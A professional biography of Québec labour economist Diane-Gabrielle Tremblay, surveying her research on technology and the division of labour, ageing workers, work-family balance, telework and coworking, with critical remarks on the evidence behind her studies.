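# Diane-Gabrielle Tremblay: a professional biography

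## Education and early research on computers at work, to 2001

Diane-Gabrielle Tremblay is a Québec labour economist who studies how jobs change when employers introduce new technology, schedules or ways of dividing tasks. She is a professor of human resources management at TÉLUQ, where she has worked since 1988. The Université du Québec (2021) lists telework, work-family balance and local economic development among her subjects. It also credits her with 68 books and several hundred articles, though that count comes from her employer's press release.

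TÉLUQ, founded in 1972, is one of the ten institutions in the Université du Québec network. It is the only French-language university in North America devoted to distance education, and as of 2021 it had about 18,000 students a year.

Tremblay trained in labour economics and the sociology of work, and the difference between them matters for her later work. Labour economists study wages, hiring and unemployment, and most start from supply and demand. Sociologists of work look inside the workplace at who does which task, who gives the orders and whose work counts as skilled. If a bank installed a new computer system, an economist would probably start by counting the tellers and checking their pay, while a sociologist would want to see what the tellers now do all day.

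Tremblay's profile on the website of AGRH, a French-speaking association of human resources scholars, *Diane Gabrielle Tremblay*, lists a bachelor's degree in translation and languages from the Université de Montréal, then a bachelor's and a master's in economics from the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). In Paris she took a DEA, a French pre-doctoral diploma, in the sociology of work at Paris VII, and a doctorate in labour economics at Paris I. Her thesis is dated 1989, so she finished it after joining TÉLUQ. She wrote in a later research note that it was about innovation and human resources management in Canadian banking. Her post is in human resources management, but TÉLUQ's faculty page still lists labour economics among her courses.

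### Institutionalist economics and the banks

The thesis was based on institutionalist labour economics, which explains jobs and wages by rules, organizations and bargaining as well as by supply and demand. In *Innovations technologiques et organisation du travail*, Tremblay (2003) called it a minority tradition in economics, though a lively one in Québec, and divided its history into three generations.

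John Commons, the best known of the first generation, objected to economists who borrowed their models from physics. He argued that people make rules and organize on purpose, and he defined an institution as "collective action in control, liberation, and expansion of individual action". A seniority rule, for instance, limits what a manager may do and gives an employee something to plan around. After the Second World War, John Dunlop and others kept the market as their framework but studied collective bargaining within it. Tremblay took most from the next generation, the American economists Peter Doeringer, Michael Piore and Paul Osterman, who started by studying poverty in the United States and went on to develop the theory of the internal labour market.

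An internal labour market is the set of rules by which a firm selects its employees, assigns them to jobs and moves them between jobs. For example, a bank might hire outsiders only as tellers. A teller who stays gets training, moves to the loans desk and may eventually run the branch. Outsiders can't apply for the loans desk at any wage, because the bank fills it by promoting tellers. The standard, or neoclassical, model assumes a single labour market of interchangeable workers who move wherever pay is better, so it doesn't allow for such rules.

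In the standard model, a computer changes how many workers a firm wants, and wages adjust. In a firm with an internal labour market, the effect also depends heavily on who is trained to use the computer and whether the new work can lead to promotion. Tremblay associated career ladders with stable, innovative firms whose employees stay and whose productivity rises. In her account, firms without them have high turnover and maintain their productivity only for a while. The causation could run the other way, since a stable, profitable bank can afford to offer career ladders.

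The thesis applied this to Canadian banks. Research on technology and employment had mostly looked at process innovation, or new ways of doing existing work, such as a machine that sorts cheques. Tremblay showed that the banks were innovating in several ways at once, mostly through product innovation, the launch of new services. This makes job losses harder to forecast. A machine that does existing work faster saves labour, but a new financial service needs people to explain and sell it, and they may need skills that the old tellers lacked.

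She kept publishing on banks until the mid-1990s. TÉLUQ's *Publications, par année et par type* lists a 1991 chapter on computerization and the redirection of women's skills, a 1992 article linking innovation to internal labour markets, and a 1995 chapter on the division of labour in Canadian banking. A journal of Ukraine's Academy of Sciences published a Russian translation of one of the banking papers in two parts.

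Tremblay also turned the theory into a textbook, *Économie du travail*, first published in 1990. The sixth edition ran to 474 pages, according to TÉLUQ's *Économie du travail* (2022). It begins with the facts of the labour market in Québec and Canada, including self-employment and insecure jobs, and then compares rival explanations, from the neoclassical economists through Keynes to the institutionalists.

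### The trial of a credit expert system

Tremblay also wrote about expert systems, an older form of artificial intelligence in which a program applies rules taken from human specialists to reach or suggest a decision. A Government of Canada (1985) text described their main ingredient as heuristics, the rules of good judgement that characterize how experts work. It also reported that the computer industry hoped for a world market above US$1.2 billion within five years. Paquette (2014) reports in *Applications des systèmes à base de connaissances* that a TÉLUQ survey at the start of 1990 found 27 expert-system projects in Québec.

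In the spring of 1991, *ICO*, a Québec journal of artificial intelligence and cognitive science, published Tremblay's twelve-page article on the trial of an expert system for granting credit. According to the title, the system was for both training and decision-making. She returned to the trial of a credit expert system, apparently the same one, in a 34-page chapter for a 1993 book on evaluating technology in firms. The chapter put more emphasis on users. Its title describes a study of how their ways of participating in computer systems had evolved, with the credit trial as the case. Neither title mentions a lender or a result.

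Paquette's description of a system at the Desjardins caisses populaires, Québec's financial cooperatives, includes a rule that shows how such a program works: *If the applicant is a salaried employee, and the employer's reference is bad, then rate the applicant's job stability as weak.* Paquette does not mention Tremblay, and only the subject and the years connect that system with the one she studied.

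The program worked by elimination. To rate the job stability of a borrower called J. L., it first listed the four rules that could determine the rating. It eliminated the rule about bad references because J. L.'s employer had given good ones. The next rule applied to people on probation. J. L.'s file had no information on this, so the program displayed a question for the loan officer, who answered no, and it eliminated that rule too. A rule for "excellent" stability required a long stay in the current job, but the program calculated from the dates that J. L. had been there only seven months. The last rule also took the previous job into account. J. L. had spent four and a half years there and was moving up, so the program rated the stability "good" and used that rating in its recommendation on the loan.

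The rules came from an employee with 15 years' experience, whom a consultant interviewed every week for four months. The first version had 150 rules. When three other credit specialists tested it in 1988, its recommendation differed from the branch's decision in a fifth of cases. The developers found that the branch's standards differed from head office's, and they rebuilt the system with about 500 rules. As an institutionalist might expect, recording one expert's knowledge was not enough, because someone also had to decide whether the software would apply the branch's standards or head office's.

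Three branches eventually used the system. It cost less than $200,000, and its designers hoped it would both advise new loan officers and train them, the two uses named in Tremblay's 1991 title. Paquette credits it with quicker decisions, fewer errors and smaller losses, but gives no figures for these improvements.

### Technology, jobs and the division of labour

In 1995 Tremblay took up the broader question of how technological change affects employment in "L'effet des changements technologiques sur l'emploi : mythes et constats" (myths and findings), an article for the Québec review *Possibles*. Two years later, the association of Québec economists asked at its annual conference whether technological change was good or bad for employment and working conditions.

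Tremblay replied in the conference paper, which she reissued as the 2003 research note, that the first half of the question is very hard to answer. National statistics show jobs appearing and disappearing, but too many things change at once to attribute this to technology alone. Working conditions were hard to assess because data were lacking. France's labour ministry regularly surveyed matters such as autonomy and monotony, and Tremblay knew of nothing comparable in Canada. She therefore studied individual firms, but even there she declined to say how much of any change was due to technology. She showed only that the effects varied with the workplace and the worker's sex. Her position is defensible, but it doesn't settle whether technology had increased or reduced the number of jobs in Québec.

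Tremblay conducted the survey behind the paper with Monique K. de Sève, a research officer at TÉLUQ. In *Formes persistantes et changeantes de la division sexuelle du travail*, Tremblay and de Sève (1996) set out to test the popular thesis of the German sociologists Horst Kern and Michael Schumann that new production methods were undoing the old division of labour and giving workers broader, more skilled jobs. Tremblay and de Sève objected that this kind of research had mostly covered men, in industries such as cars, steel and paper.

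They studied ten Québec firms between May 1994 and January 1995. Four were industrial (fruit juice, poultry, dairy products and paper) and six were in services, including a restaurant, a caisse populaire, a television company and two newspapers. They collected questionnaires from 118 women and 66 men, 184 in all, and interviewed 78 people. Tremblay's publication list gives the sample as "about a hundred" employees, which is too low. In both kinds of firm, about two-thirds of the women and two-thirds of the men had experienced the introduction of new technology, but the women and men differed on what came with it.

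| Share reporting, after the changes | Women, industry | Men, industry | Women, services | Men, services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wider range of tasks | 60.0% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Higher skills | 26.6% | 62.1% | 35.6% | 54.1% |
| More autonomy | 47.0% | 51.7% | 38.4% | 62.2% |
| Automation of their own work | 35.5% | 34.5% | 46.6% | 29.7% |
| More repetitive work | 33.3% | 31.0% | 27.4% | 10.8% |

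In the first two rows, most women had acquired more tasks, but far fewer thought they had become more skilled. Tremblay and de Sève interpreted this as horizontal versatility, meaning more duties at the same level. They also called it "cut-rate versatility", a harsher term borrowed from the French sociologist Danièle Kergoat. Men more often got vertical versatility, which brings new skills and, in principle, a better chance of promotion.

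The sample was small, and the 62.1% of industrial men represents 18 people out of 29. Employers limited how many employees the researchers could meet, and every firm had a union affiliated with the Confédération des syndicats nationaux, which helped choose the sample. Women and men also often held different posts, so the skills gap partly reflects the jobs they started in. Tremblay and de Sève were studying that segregation, but it makes it harder to tell how much the technology added to the gap. They also concluded that automation and repetition had affected women more than men. Their figures support this for services, but in industry the results for women and men are nearly equal. The men's new skills had not improved their prospects much either, as 62% of men in industry and 78% in services saw little chance of promotion, slightly higher shares than among the women.

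The individual firms show more clearly how the division held. The juice maker bought a German production line. Men mostly ran it, while women attached spouts and worked at the case packer. At the caisse populaire, a new computer system printed standard letters and did part of the work overnight, but at the time of the survey staff still tended to use the old method out of habit.

The paper company had cut 90 jobs in 1992 and merged the tasks of three posts into one. The reorganization allowed some women to become machine operators and forklift drivers. Hardly any became mechanics, and none worked on the paper machine, supposedly because the work was too hard physically. Tremblay and de Sève noted that men often find such work hard too but hesitate to admit it.

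They attributed the openings that did occur to cost-cutting. Managers wanted fewer employees who could each do more, and whether that helped women into men's jobs or gave them extra duties depended on the firm. Tremblay presented the findings abroad until 1998, by which time she was also publishing on ageing workers and working time.

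## The Canada Research Chair and the alliance on working time and ageing, from 2002

In 2002 Tremblay took up a Canada Research Chair at TÉLUQ. The Canadian government funds these chairs so that universities can give chosen professors more time and money for research. Hers covered the "socio-organizational challenges of the knowledge economy", and she held it until 2016, according to CareerWise, a Canadian career development website. A biography for a 2021 conference lists her term as 2002 to 2016 "and again from 2009–2016", which can't be right, because the second period falls inside the first. Senior chairs have seven-year terms, so 2009 was probably the year of a renewal.

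In a knowledge economy, producing, sharing and using knowledge is a main source of value. Most of what a video game studio sells, for instance, comes from what its employees know how to do, and better computers can't make up for the loss if they leave or stop sharing ideas. Tremblay's programme dealt with how people and firms share knowledge in such an economy, where skilled workers choose to live, and how they fit a job around the rest of their lives.

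The programme was broad. Université TÉLUQ's *Canada Research Chair on the Socio-Organizational Challenges of the Knowledge Economy* lists 114 publications, most of them with co-authors. Tarek Ben Hassen, Juan-Luis Klein and Tremblay studied the cluster of aeronautics firms around Montréal. Sébastien Darchen and Tremblay compared the policies behind the video game industries of Montréal and Melbourne, and Amina Yagoubi worked with her on the careers of fashion designers. The list also covers hotel staff, call-centre agents, nurses and restaurant workers, so the term "knowledge economy" only loosely describes much of the research.

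### Freelance IT workers and science students

Self-employed computer specialists fit the label better. Tremblay studied them with Émilie Genin, a postdoctoral researcher at the chair whose doctoral thesis was on managers' work and how it spills into their private time. In their first article, they examined why IT professionals choose self-employment, considering money, autonomy and work-life balance as reasons. The article appeared in an English-language journal, and Tremblay and Genin (2008) put a French version online as one of the chair's research notes.

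In their next article, *IT self-employed workers between constraint and flexibility*, Tremblay and Genin (2010) used quantitative and qualitative data to examine how much autonomy these workers have. They distinguished strategic autonomy, the ability to choose one's work objectives, from operational autonomy, the ability to choose the methods. For example, a freelance programmer might choose to take only database projects but have to use the client's software and work in its office. She would have strategic autonomy but little operational autonomy.

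Strategic autonomy was associated with education and expertise, while operational autonomy was associated with the type of client and contract. So going freelance doesn't free a worker from other people's rules about how to do the job, and high qualifications may not help much. The results are correlations, though. Experts may be better at finding undemanding clients, which would make the effects of personal and contractual factors hard to separate.

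The other study tested the creative class thesis, which was then popular with city governments. The thesis, associated with the American urbanist Richard Florida, holds that talented people choose cities for their quality of place, such as their culture, tolerance and street life, and that economic growth follows them. In *What attracts and retains knowledge workers/students*, Darchen and Tremblay (2010) used questionnaires and interviews to examine whether this held for science and technology students in Montréal and Ottawa who were deciding where to live after graduation. They expected the students to favour the more creative environment.

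The students cared more about career opportunities. The only major difference between the two cities was that quality of life did more to attract and keep people in Ottawa than in Montréal. Darchen and Tremblay said their results qualified the importance of the various factors in the creative class thesis, but they did not reject the thesis.

That caution was sensible, because students are an imperfect stand-in for knowledge workers. Tremblay and Darchen (2010) explicitly used them as a proxy in *The creative class thesis and the mobility patterns of knowledge workers*, a companion article on Montréal. Someone looking for a first job has good reason to put the job first, and might give more weight to schools, parks or concert halls at 40. The students were also describing their plans, which can change when an offer arrives. This evidence still suggests that a city that wants to keep its engineering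 graduates should give employers priority over festivals.

### The research alliance

In 2009 Tremblay became director of a community-university research alliance (ARUC in French, CURA in English) on ages, working time and life outside work. The federal Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council funded it through a programme for such alliances (Tremblay, 2013). The programme was based on the hypothesis that universities, community groups, unions and associations would produce new knowledge and better meet the community's needs if they worked together as equal partners.

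The alliance planned surveys on work-family balance, the end of careers, ageing and the use of time, in Québec and in comparison with other countries. Université TÉLUQ advertised for someone to review the literature, conduct interviews and write reports with the partners. The programme of the alliance's 2010 conference (ARUC-GATS, 2010) lists a talk on services for employees by Nadia Dodeler, a doctoral student in the alliance, and Jean-Christophe Cuttaz of the organization Commodus. Another talk was about a "time agency" meant to help residents of the rural county of Charlevoix-Est combine work and personal life.

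By its 2012 conference, the alliance was describing its subject in more general terms. ARUC-GATS's announcement, *Colloque annuel de l'ARUC sur la gestion des âges* (2012), listed the "porosity" of social times, or the blurring of work and private life, among the central themes. The alliance was interested in how workers, parents and employers experience time and how they negotiate when their schedules conflict.

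### Theorizing and acting at once

Tremblay later studied partnership research itself. In *Les recherches partenariales/collaboratives*, Tremblay and Demers (2018) asked whether researchers can theorize and act at the same time. They studied a single university rather than the alliance, though they also drew on their own experience of partnership research. They emailed 60 people at the university between October 2014 and January 2015 and got 14 replies, from fields including education, urban studies and the natural sciences. They then analysed interviews with eight professors.

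Partnership research has a fairly long history in Québec. The Université du Québec, founded to widen access to higher education, set up a service to work with the community, and in 1984 the province's education ministry created a fund for such projects. The federal alliances came later. In principle the partners take part from beginning to end. The professors described something less equal:

| Stage | What partners usually do | What researchers usually do |
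|---|---|---|
| Defining the project | Help set objectives and suggest workplaces to study | Approach the partners, more often than the reverse |
| Grant application | React to a draft, perhaps add a paragraph | Write it |
| Method and data collection | Help reach participants, for example through a union newsletter | Choose the method and collect the data |
| Analysis | Comment on what the results might mean | Do the analysis |
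| Making results known | Ask for readable versions and pass them on | Write the reports |

In two cases the partners also took part in analysing the data. Both partner organizations employed people with university research training, which probably explains the exception better than goodwill does. Tremblay and Demers therefore suggested including people who are both practitioners and researchers, and training researchers among practitioners.

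Time was one of the main difficulties. University researchers need time to check their results and train students, while some partners want the findings almost as soon as the project begins. One science professor had to remind an industrial partner that professors also teach. Researchers can also lose a partner, as in another project where the partner organization's new director wanted nothing to do with the research.

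The hardest disputes were about which questions to ask. In a study of nurses' injuries, the researchers wanted to ask whether nurses would be injured less if the employer reduced their workload. A partner representing employers objected to the wording because nurses would obviously say yes and the employer would then have to deal with the answer. The researchers negotiated a new wording that still let them document the factor they wanted to study. The outcome was fairly benign, but it shows how a partner with a stake in the results can influence the data before collection begins.

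Another professor worried about groups that want research to support their political demands. He told them he couldn't help them if he just told them what they wanted to hear. He dealt with this by working on two agendas at once. The partner, a bureaucratic organization, wanted an answer to one narrow question, so he had his students ask about that and also pursue whatever else the interviewees raised. He could then show the partner how matters that seemed peripheral affected its question.

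This may be the article's best answer to the question in its title. It gives the partner something it can use and the researcher material for a wider explanation. Other professors accepted more of a trade-off. One said the research served the partners' objectives more than the development of science, although it served both.

Tremblay and Demers concluded that researchers and practitioners can produce theoretical and practical knowledge together if they agree on objectives, adjust their schedules and build trust over time, partly by meeting outside formal sessions. They compared such projects to communities of practice, groups of people who share a field and learn by exchanging experience. The conditions are plausible, but the evidence comes from professors who already do this kind of research, and fewer than a quarter of those contacted took part. Tremblay and Demers also report that partners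 find the results better suited to their needs, but this is the professors' impression, since the study included no interviews with partners.

### Keeping older workers

Tremblay worked on ageing workers long before the alliance, including in the 1990s with the economists Diane Bellemare and Lise Poulin Simon. In November 2007, two years before the alliance began, TÉLUQ hosted a conference called "Halte à la retraite !", roughly "Stop retirement!". *D'une culture de retraite vers un nouveau management des âges* (Tremblay, 2007), a book she edited, likewise argued in its title that Québec should move from a culture of retirement to a new way of managing people of different ages.

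Writing for CareerWise, Tremblay argued for acting early because employers find it easier to keep people in work than to bring them back once they have retired. In *Ces retraités qui deviennent « experts »*, Chamahian and Tremblay (2011) studied retirees whom the public service rehired as experts, often in their former workplaces. Many returned on contract, which put them at risk of losing access to internal training. In the terms of Tremblay's thesis, they had returned to work outside the internal labour market. An employer might value them for what they already know and see little reason to train them.

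The alliance also studied working hours. In a 2011 article, Thibauld Moulaert, Bernard Fusulier and Tremblay compared how Belgium and Québec managed working time to extend careers. A year later, Tremblay and Fedwa Jebli asked whether changing the schedules of people near retirement would encourage them to stay. This work connects the two subjects in the alliance's name, working time and ageing, since a 62-year-old who would refuse another five years of full-time work might accept three days a week.

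By 2022 her research on attracting and retaining experienced workers had found that university graduates were more interested than others in extending their careers. This fits earlier Québec studies in which white-collar employees stayed on more than manual workers did. It also complicates the slogan of 2007, because the idea that retirement can wait may appeal to a professor or an accountant, but a roofer with a bad back would probably need a different job before wanting to work longer.

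In 2024 Tremblay published an article on how employers see experienced workers and what they do to keep them. TÉLUQ also lists several short pieces she wrote for practitioners in 2023. In one, she asked whether employers could extend the careers of ageing workers, and answered in the title that they could. Others covered age discrimination and employees who care for a relative.

### Parental leave, family life and public policy

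The other large subject was work-family balance. Québec has run its own parental insurance plan since 2006, with up to five weeks of paid leave reserved for fathers. Tremblay's titles often address the gap between having a right to leave and using it at work. In a 2011 article, she and Genin called parental leave an important employee right but an organizational challenge.

She mostly studied this one occupation at a time. Université TÉLUQ lists studies of police officers, nurses, hotel workers and lawyers, among others. In 2018 Marta Choroszewicz and Tremblay compared the cultural and professional barriers that keep male lawyers in Helsinki and Montréal from taking paternity and parental leave. Lawyers are a useful case because many depend on clients and on the good opinion of senior partners, so a father with a legal right to five weeks away can still worry about who will be handling his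 files when he gets back.

Tremblay also studied which employers offer more support for balancing work and family. With Elmustapha Najem, she examined whether unionized workplaces in Canada did. In a 2012 article, she asked the same about the social economy, the sector of cooperatives and non-profit organizations, and asked in the title whether its more democratic management might be the reason. These institutionalist questions are hard to settle because people who care about family time may choose such employers in the first place.

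The effect of this research on public policy is less clear than her university suggests. When TÉLUQ gave Tremblay a new chair in 2021, its director general, Lucie Laflamme, said that Tremblay's research and lectures had contributed a great deal to Québec's policies on work-family balance and parental leave, and to companies' practices. This was praise from an employer at a launch, and the statement, in Université TÉLUQ's *Lancement de la Chaire de recherche sur les enjeux socio-organisationnels* (2021), names no law, committee or company.

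Québec's labour ministry published her 2014 article on lawyers who are parents in its review, *Regards sur le travail*, so it was at least circulating her findings. This doesn't show that officials changed a rule because of them. The alliance cannot have helped to create the parental insurance plan, which predates it by three years, but its research could have informed later changes to the plan.

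### Editing a journal of political economy

Tremblay has also helped run *Interventions économiques / Papers in Political Economy*, the only French-language journal of political economy in Canada. According to its *Presentation of the journal*, a group of young economists founded it in 1978 as *Interventions critiques en économie politique*. It stopped appearing in 1997 and returned in 2002 as a free online journal, which TÉLUQ hosted until it moved to the OpenEdition platform in 2010.

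Interventions économiques publishes heterodox economics (work outside the neoclassical mainstream) and research on labour, public policy and international trade, so it suits an institutionalist such as Tremblay. Most articles are in French, with some in English and occasionally Spanish, and many issues have a single theme and guest editors. The journal also publishes interviews, debates and book reviews, including Tremblay's 2018 review of a book on the fight over Sunday work.

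The same 2018 issue listed Tremblay and Christian Deblock as the contacts for manuscripts, as did Interventions économiques (2021). The journal joined Érudit, a Québec publishing platform, in 2023, and its page there (*Revue Interventions économiques Papers in Political Economy*) lists Michèle Rioux and Tremblay as managing editors. Tremblay's editorial role therefore dates from 2018 at the latest, and may well be older, since TÉLUQ hosted the relaunch.

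Tremblay and Marco Alberio edited the May 2024 issue of Interventions économiques, on ageing and the life course, which included her article on how employers retain experienced workers. Guest editors often contribute to their own issues, but Tremblay also helped run the journal. Its rules require double-blind review of every manuscript by at least two outside reviewers, and by a third if the first two disagree.

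## Telework, coworking and academic honours, 2010 to 2026

Telework is paid work done away from the employer's premises using digital technology. Tremblay had studied it for about two decades when the COVID-19 pandemic sent much of Québec's workforce home. In 2001 she wrote a report on it for CEFRIO, a Québec research centre on information technology in organizations. In 2006 she, Renaud Paquet and Elmustapha Najem asked whether telework helped people balance work and family or worsened the conflict between the two.

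In 2010 she and Laurent Taskin wrote about managing teleworkers. Laborie, Abord de Chatillon and Bernard (2021) cite their article when describing a common worry among managers that telework loosens employees' ties to the organization. Supervision is also a practical problem, because managers can't see teleworkers at their desks and have to judge them by results, such as the number of insurance claims they settle by Friday. Management by results can give employees more of what Tremblay and Genin called operational autonomy, because they choose how and when to do the work. But if the target is too high, they may have to work in the evening to meet it.

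### Mobile workers in Belgium

Her most detailed figures from before the pandemic come from a 2004 survey of a large information technology company in Belgium. The company's "mobile working" programme covered work at home, at a client's office or in a satellite office. Of 3,752 employees, 1,343 replied. Thomsin and Tremblay examined who took part in the programme and what they thought of it in *Le télétravail sous forme de « mobile working »* (2007). They returned to the subject in an English article, *Telework and mobile working* (Tremblay and Thomsin, 2012).

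About 65% of respondents did some mobile work. The share was 82% among those with a connection supplied by the company and 25% among those without one. It was 71% among men and 44% among women. Age made no significant difference, although Tremblay and Thomsin had expected it to.

The gap between men and women probably has a lot to do with their jobs. Only 21% of secretarial staff and 28% of administrative staff did mobile work, while most groups of managers were above 80%. The 2007 note doesn't compare men and women in the same job, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to jobs. It also misreads its own table when it says that parents did mobile work at more than twice the rate of other employees. Parents outnumbered other employees by more than two to one among the mobile workers, mostly because the company employed more parents. The rates were 67% for parents and 59% for the others.

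The mobile workers rated the importance of 22 possible benefits and 15 possible drawbacks on a five-point scale. These are some of the average scores:

| Benefit | Importance | Drawback | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at work | 4.01 | Loss of team spirit | 2.97 |
| Less time lost travelling | 3.93 | Social isolation | 2.84 |
| Better organization of working time | 3.84 | Confusion of work and family life | 2.83 |
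| Less stress | 3.47 | More work | 2.60 |
| Flexible hours | 3.33 | Being out of the manager's sight | 2.57 |

The benefits of telework clearly outweighed the drawbacks for these employees, but they were less satisfied with its effect on stress. Stress reduction scored 3.47 for importance but only 2.87 for satisfaction, the widest shortfall among the benefits. The employees were also a favourable group for telework, because their technology company encouraged it, 78% of all respondents were men, and people who disliked mobile work could often avoid it.

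### Working parents in the pandemic

In March 2020, Tremblay (2020) put telework at around 10% in many countries, much of it occasional, and noted that some employees had to ask permission each time. She thought it might last beyond the crisis, but pointed out that it had not lasted after the 2003 SARS outbreak.

The Institut de la statistique du Québec, the province's statistics agency, reports that just under 7% of the workforce worked most of their hours at home in early 2020. The share rose to about 40% in April and later fell, but it stayed far above its earlier level.

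Tremblay and Sophie Mathieu of the Vanier Institute of the Family studied the effects on families. Their 2022 article, *La conciliation emploi-famille chez les mères et les pères québécois*, uses three online surveys of Québec workers with family responsibilities. The polling firm Léger questioned 3,006 people in January 2018, 3,006 in May 2020 and 3,022 in March 2021.

Balancing work and family seemed to get easier. In 2018, 58% of men and 52% of women called it easy. In May 2020, with schools and daycares closed, 65% of men and 58% of women did, and by March 2021 the figures were 67% and 66%. The gap between men and women narrowed from six percentage points in 2018 to one in 2021.

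In 2021, 59% of the women surveyed and 46% of the men said that balancing work and family was an important source of stress. The women's figure had been 69% in 2018. Men were also more likely to say that their partner did at least half of the family tasks (84%, compared with 51% of women).

Mathieu and Tremblay's main explanation is about time. The hardest hours for working parents are early in the morning and late in the afternoon, when both their employer and their children need them. Telework removed the commute from those hours, and the lockdown removed hockey practices and the drives to them. In May 2020, 41% of teleworkers said that balancing work and family was easier than before the pandemic, compared with 28% of essential workers. But telework can ease parents' schedules without changing how they divide the work at home. A mother who saves an hour of travel and spends it on laundry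 and schoolwork still does more than her share.

The evidence for telework itself is only moderately strong. Teleworkers were also more likely than essential workers to have an understanding employer (91% against 80%), so the employer may account for some of their advantage. The three surveys questioned different people, and Mathieu and Tremblay say the surveys were not designed for comparison. The 2018 survey covered only parents with a child under 18 at home, while the later ones added people caring for a relative, which alone could have changed the figures slightly. The article also doesn't compare teleworking mothers with teleworking fathers, which would be the most useful comparison.

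Statistics Canada (2024) comes closer, with 2022 data on full-time employees across Canada. Teleworking parents spent 71 minutes more per day caring for children than other parents did, and were generally more satisfied with their work-life balance. Mothers spent 52 minutes more than fathers whether or not they teleworked. The gap may be identical because the statistical model estimated a single gap for everyone, in which case the results can't rule out a small effect of telework on it. They still fit the idea that telework gives both parents more time with their children without much changing how they divide the care.

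In Mathieu and Tremblay's survey of May 2020, 77% of women and 63% of men often or sometimes felt stressed. Gaëlle Cachat-Rosset, one of the researchers at Université Laval, told Université Laval (2024) that the sudden, compulsory move to telework stressed men more than women in Québec, because it cut people off from colleagues and resources. She was describing stress caused by the move itself, whereas the survey measured how stressed people were, with no earlier figure for the same question, and included parents and carers who weren't teleworking. The two findings could both be true if men reacted worse to losing the office but women remained more stressed overall.

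Mathieu and Tremblay (2022) also studied employers in a second article, *Parentalité, conciliation emploi-famille et composition genrée de la main-d'oeuvre dans les organisations*. They found that employers with mostly female workforces offered a wider range of work-family measures and saw more benefit in them, while those with mostly male workforces were more negative about the effects.

Based on the pandemic surveys, they proposed a government guideline on telework for Québec, modelled on a European one that invited employers' associations and unions to negotiate agreements. They also suggested giving employees the right to request flexible conditions for family reasons, as the Canada Labour Code has done since 2017 for the workers it covers. An employer could refuse but would have to justify the refusal. These proposals are fairly modest and typical of an institutionalist, since they change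 the rules of bargaining and leave the outcome to the parties.

### Hybrid work and the phone in the evening

After the lockdowns, many employers moved to hybrid work. Tremblay told Pieuvre, a Québec news site, that this model was complex, and that its difficulties included knowledge transfer, skills updating, promotion and a sense of belonging to the company. Most of these are functions of the internal labour market she had studied in the banks. For example, a new teller learns partly by overhearing how a colleague handles an awkward client, and a branch manager may promote the person she sees every day.

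Promotion may also help explain why men and women view telework differently. In the *Sondage annuel sur la conciliation famille-travail*, an annual survey on work and family, men perceived the drawbacks of telework more strongly than women did. Tremblay suggested as a possible reason that informal networks of influence at the office had traditionally favoured men, while women still carried more of the mental load at home. If so, men have more to lose by staying away from the office, but the survey didn't test this explanation. Balancing work and family had also become harder after the relative ease of the pandemic years. In the same survey, 43% of workers had difficulty doing so, up from 39% a year earlier and 33% in 2022.

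The technology that lets people work away from the office also lets them keep working at home after hours. In *The dark side of hyperconnectivity in the accounting profession*, Mansour, Mohanna and Tremblay (2021) studied accountants who use a smartphone or tablet for work outside regular hours. They examined the connection between work intensification (more work or faster work in the same time) and work-family conflict.

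They tested two ways heavy work might cause conflict. It might do so directly, for example by leaving an accountant too tired to help much at home, or indirectly, if she deals with the overflow by answering clients on her phone during supper. If most of the harm comes through the phone, a firm could help by limiting messages after six o'clock. If most of it comes directly from the workload, such a rule would do little and might just leave her with more work the next morning.

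### Coworking spaces

A coworking space is a workplace shared by people who work for different employers or for themselves. It lets teleworkers avoid both commuting and working at home, and might relieve the isolation that some of the Belgian employees complained of.

Tremblay has worked on coworking mainly with Arnaud Scaillerez and Gerhard Krauss. In 2022 she, Scaillerez and Anne-Laure Le Nadant asked whether coworking spaces were a new form of collective entrepreneurship. TÉLUQ's list of her publications also includes *The Coworking (R)evolution*, a book she edited with Krauss in 2024. She and Scaillerez contributed a chapter on how coworking relates to communities of practice and another presenting Canadian case studies. Other chapters cover coworkers' health and how the spaces help people combine their professional and personal plans.

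Much of this research is about places outside the big cities. In 2023 Baudelle, Tremblay, Krauss, Le Gall, Marinos and Ross compared coworking in such areas of Germany, France and Canada, and called the relationship between coworking and these areas paradoxical. A small town may hope that a coworking space will attract professionals, but it has fewer professionals to use one.

### Concentration in open offices

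Operators promote coworking spaces as places to meet and talk, but conversation can distract people trying to work nearby. Marlène Cheyrouze and Tremblay studied this tension for the IRSST, Québec's research institute on occupational health and safety, which funded the work. *Le travail dans les espaces ouverts et de coworking* (2024) covered 87 people in five coworking spaces and 69 in the open-plan offices of six organizations.

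The researchers watched each volunteer for two hours and noted every conversation, movement and call. The volunteer then filled in a questionnaire on how well they had concentrated, and later explained in an interview what had helped or hindered them. This method is better than a survey alone because people forget most of their interruptions.

The spontaneous conversations were short. In the coworking spaces, most were about work and took place between colleagues, usually at the same table, while chats with other coworkers were mostly informal. Sharing a room was therefore not enough to make strangers collaborate, and Cheyrouze and Tremblay concluded that the manager of the space plays an essential part in bringing them together. In the organizations, people talked about work and other matters equally often, and most conversations involved walking over to someone.

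Coworkers and employees of the organizations both planned most of their calls. Coworkers took them in phone booths, while employees made them in the open area unless they expected a call to be long or confidential or to require much participation. Several people in both groups arranged to be at home on days with important calls.

Participants in both groups rated their concentration favourably, even though the report describes noise as the main nuisance of open workplaces and intelligible speech as the worst kind. Cheyrouze and Tremblay attribute this partly to participants protecting themselves by wearing headphones, picking their seats carefully and choosing which days to come in. Someone with difficult work to finish could do it at home and come in another day to see the team.

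In a later study, *Coworking spaces and their effects on workers and working environments*, Tremblay (2025) reported that noise, distractions and layout hinder some people's productivity while others adapt easily. This is compatible with the 2024 ratings, which came from volunteers on days when they had generally decided to be there, so people who can't stand the noise were probably under-represented. The ratings don't show that staff would concentrate just as well if an employer ordered everyone back five days a week.

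Cheyrouze and Tremblay recommended that organizations allow headphones, put a fixed screen at every workstation, and have enough desks for people who work together to sit together on shared office days. They wanted employees to help redesign hybrid work, with quiet tasks at home and collective ones at the office. They recommended that new coworking spaces have phone booths with proper soundproofing, space and equipment.

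### The 2021 chair, honours and current posts

On 17 November 2021 Université TÉLUQ launched a research chair for Tremblay on the socio-organizational issues of the knowledge society. Its programme covers telework, coworking, hybrid work, work-family balance, parental leave and the changing roles of mothers and fathers. Tremblay told the university that the new chair would pursue the questions from her earlier Canada Research Chair that had changed most during the previous year.

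Three months earlier, on 25 August, the heads of the Université du Québec network, which includes her employer, TÉLUQ, had admitted her to its Cercle d'excellence. The Université du Québec said this recognized her contribution to human resources management and to the economics and sociology of work, along with her commitment to TÉLUQ. She is also a Fellow of Québec's professional order of human resources advisers.

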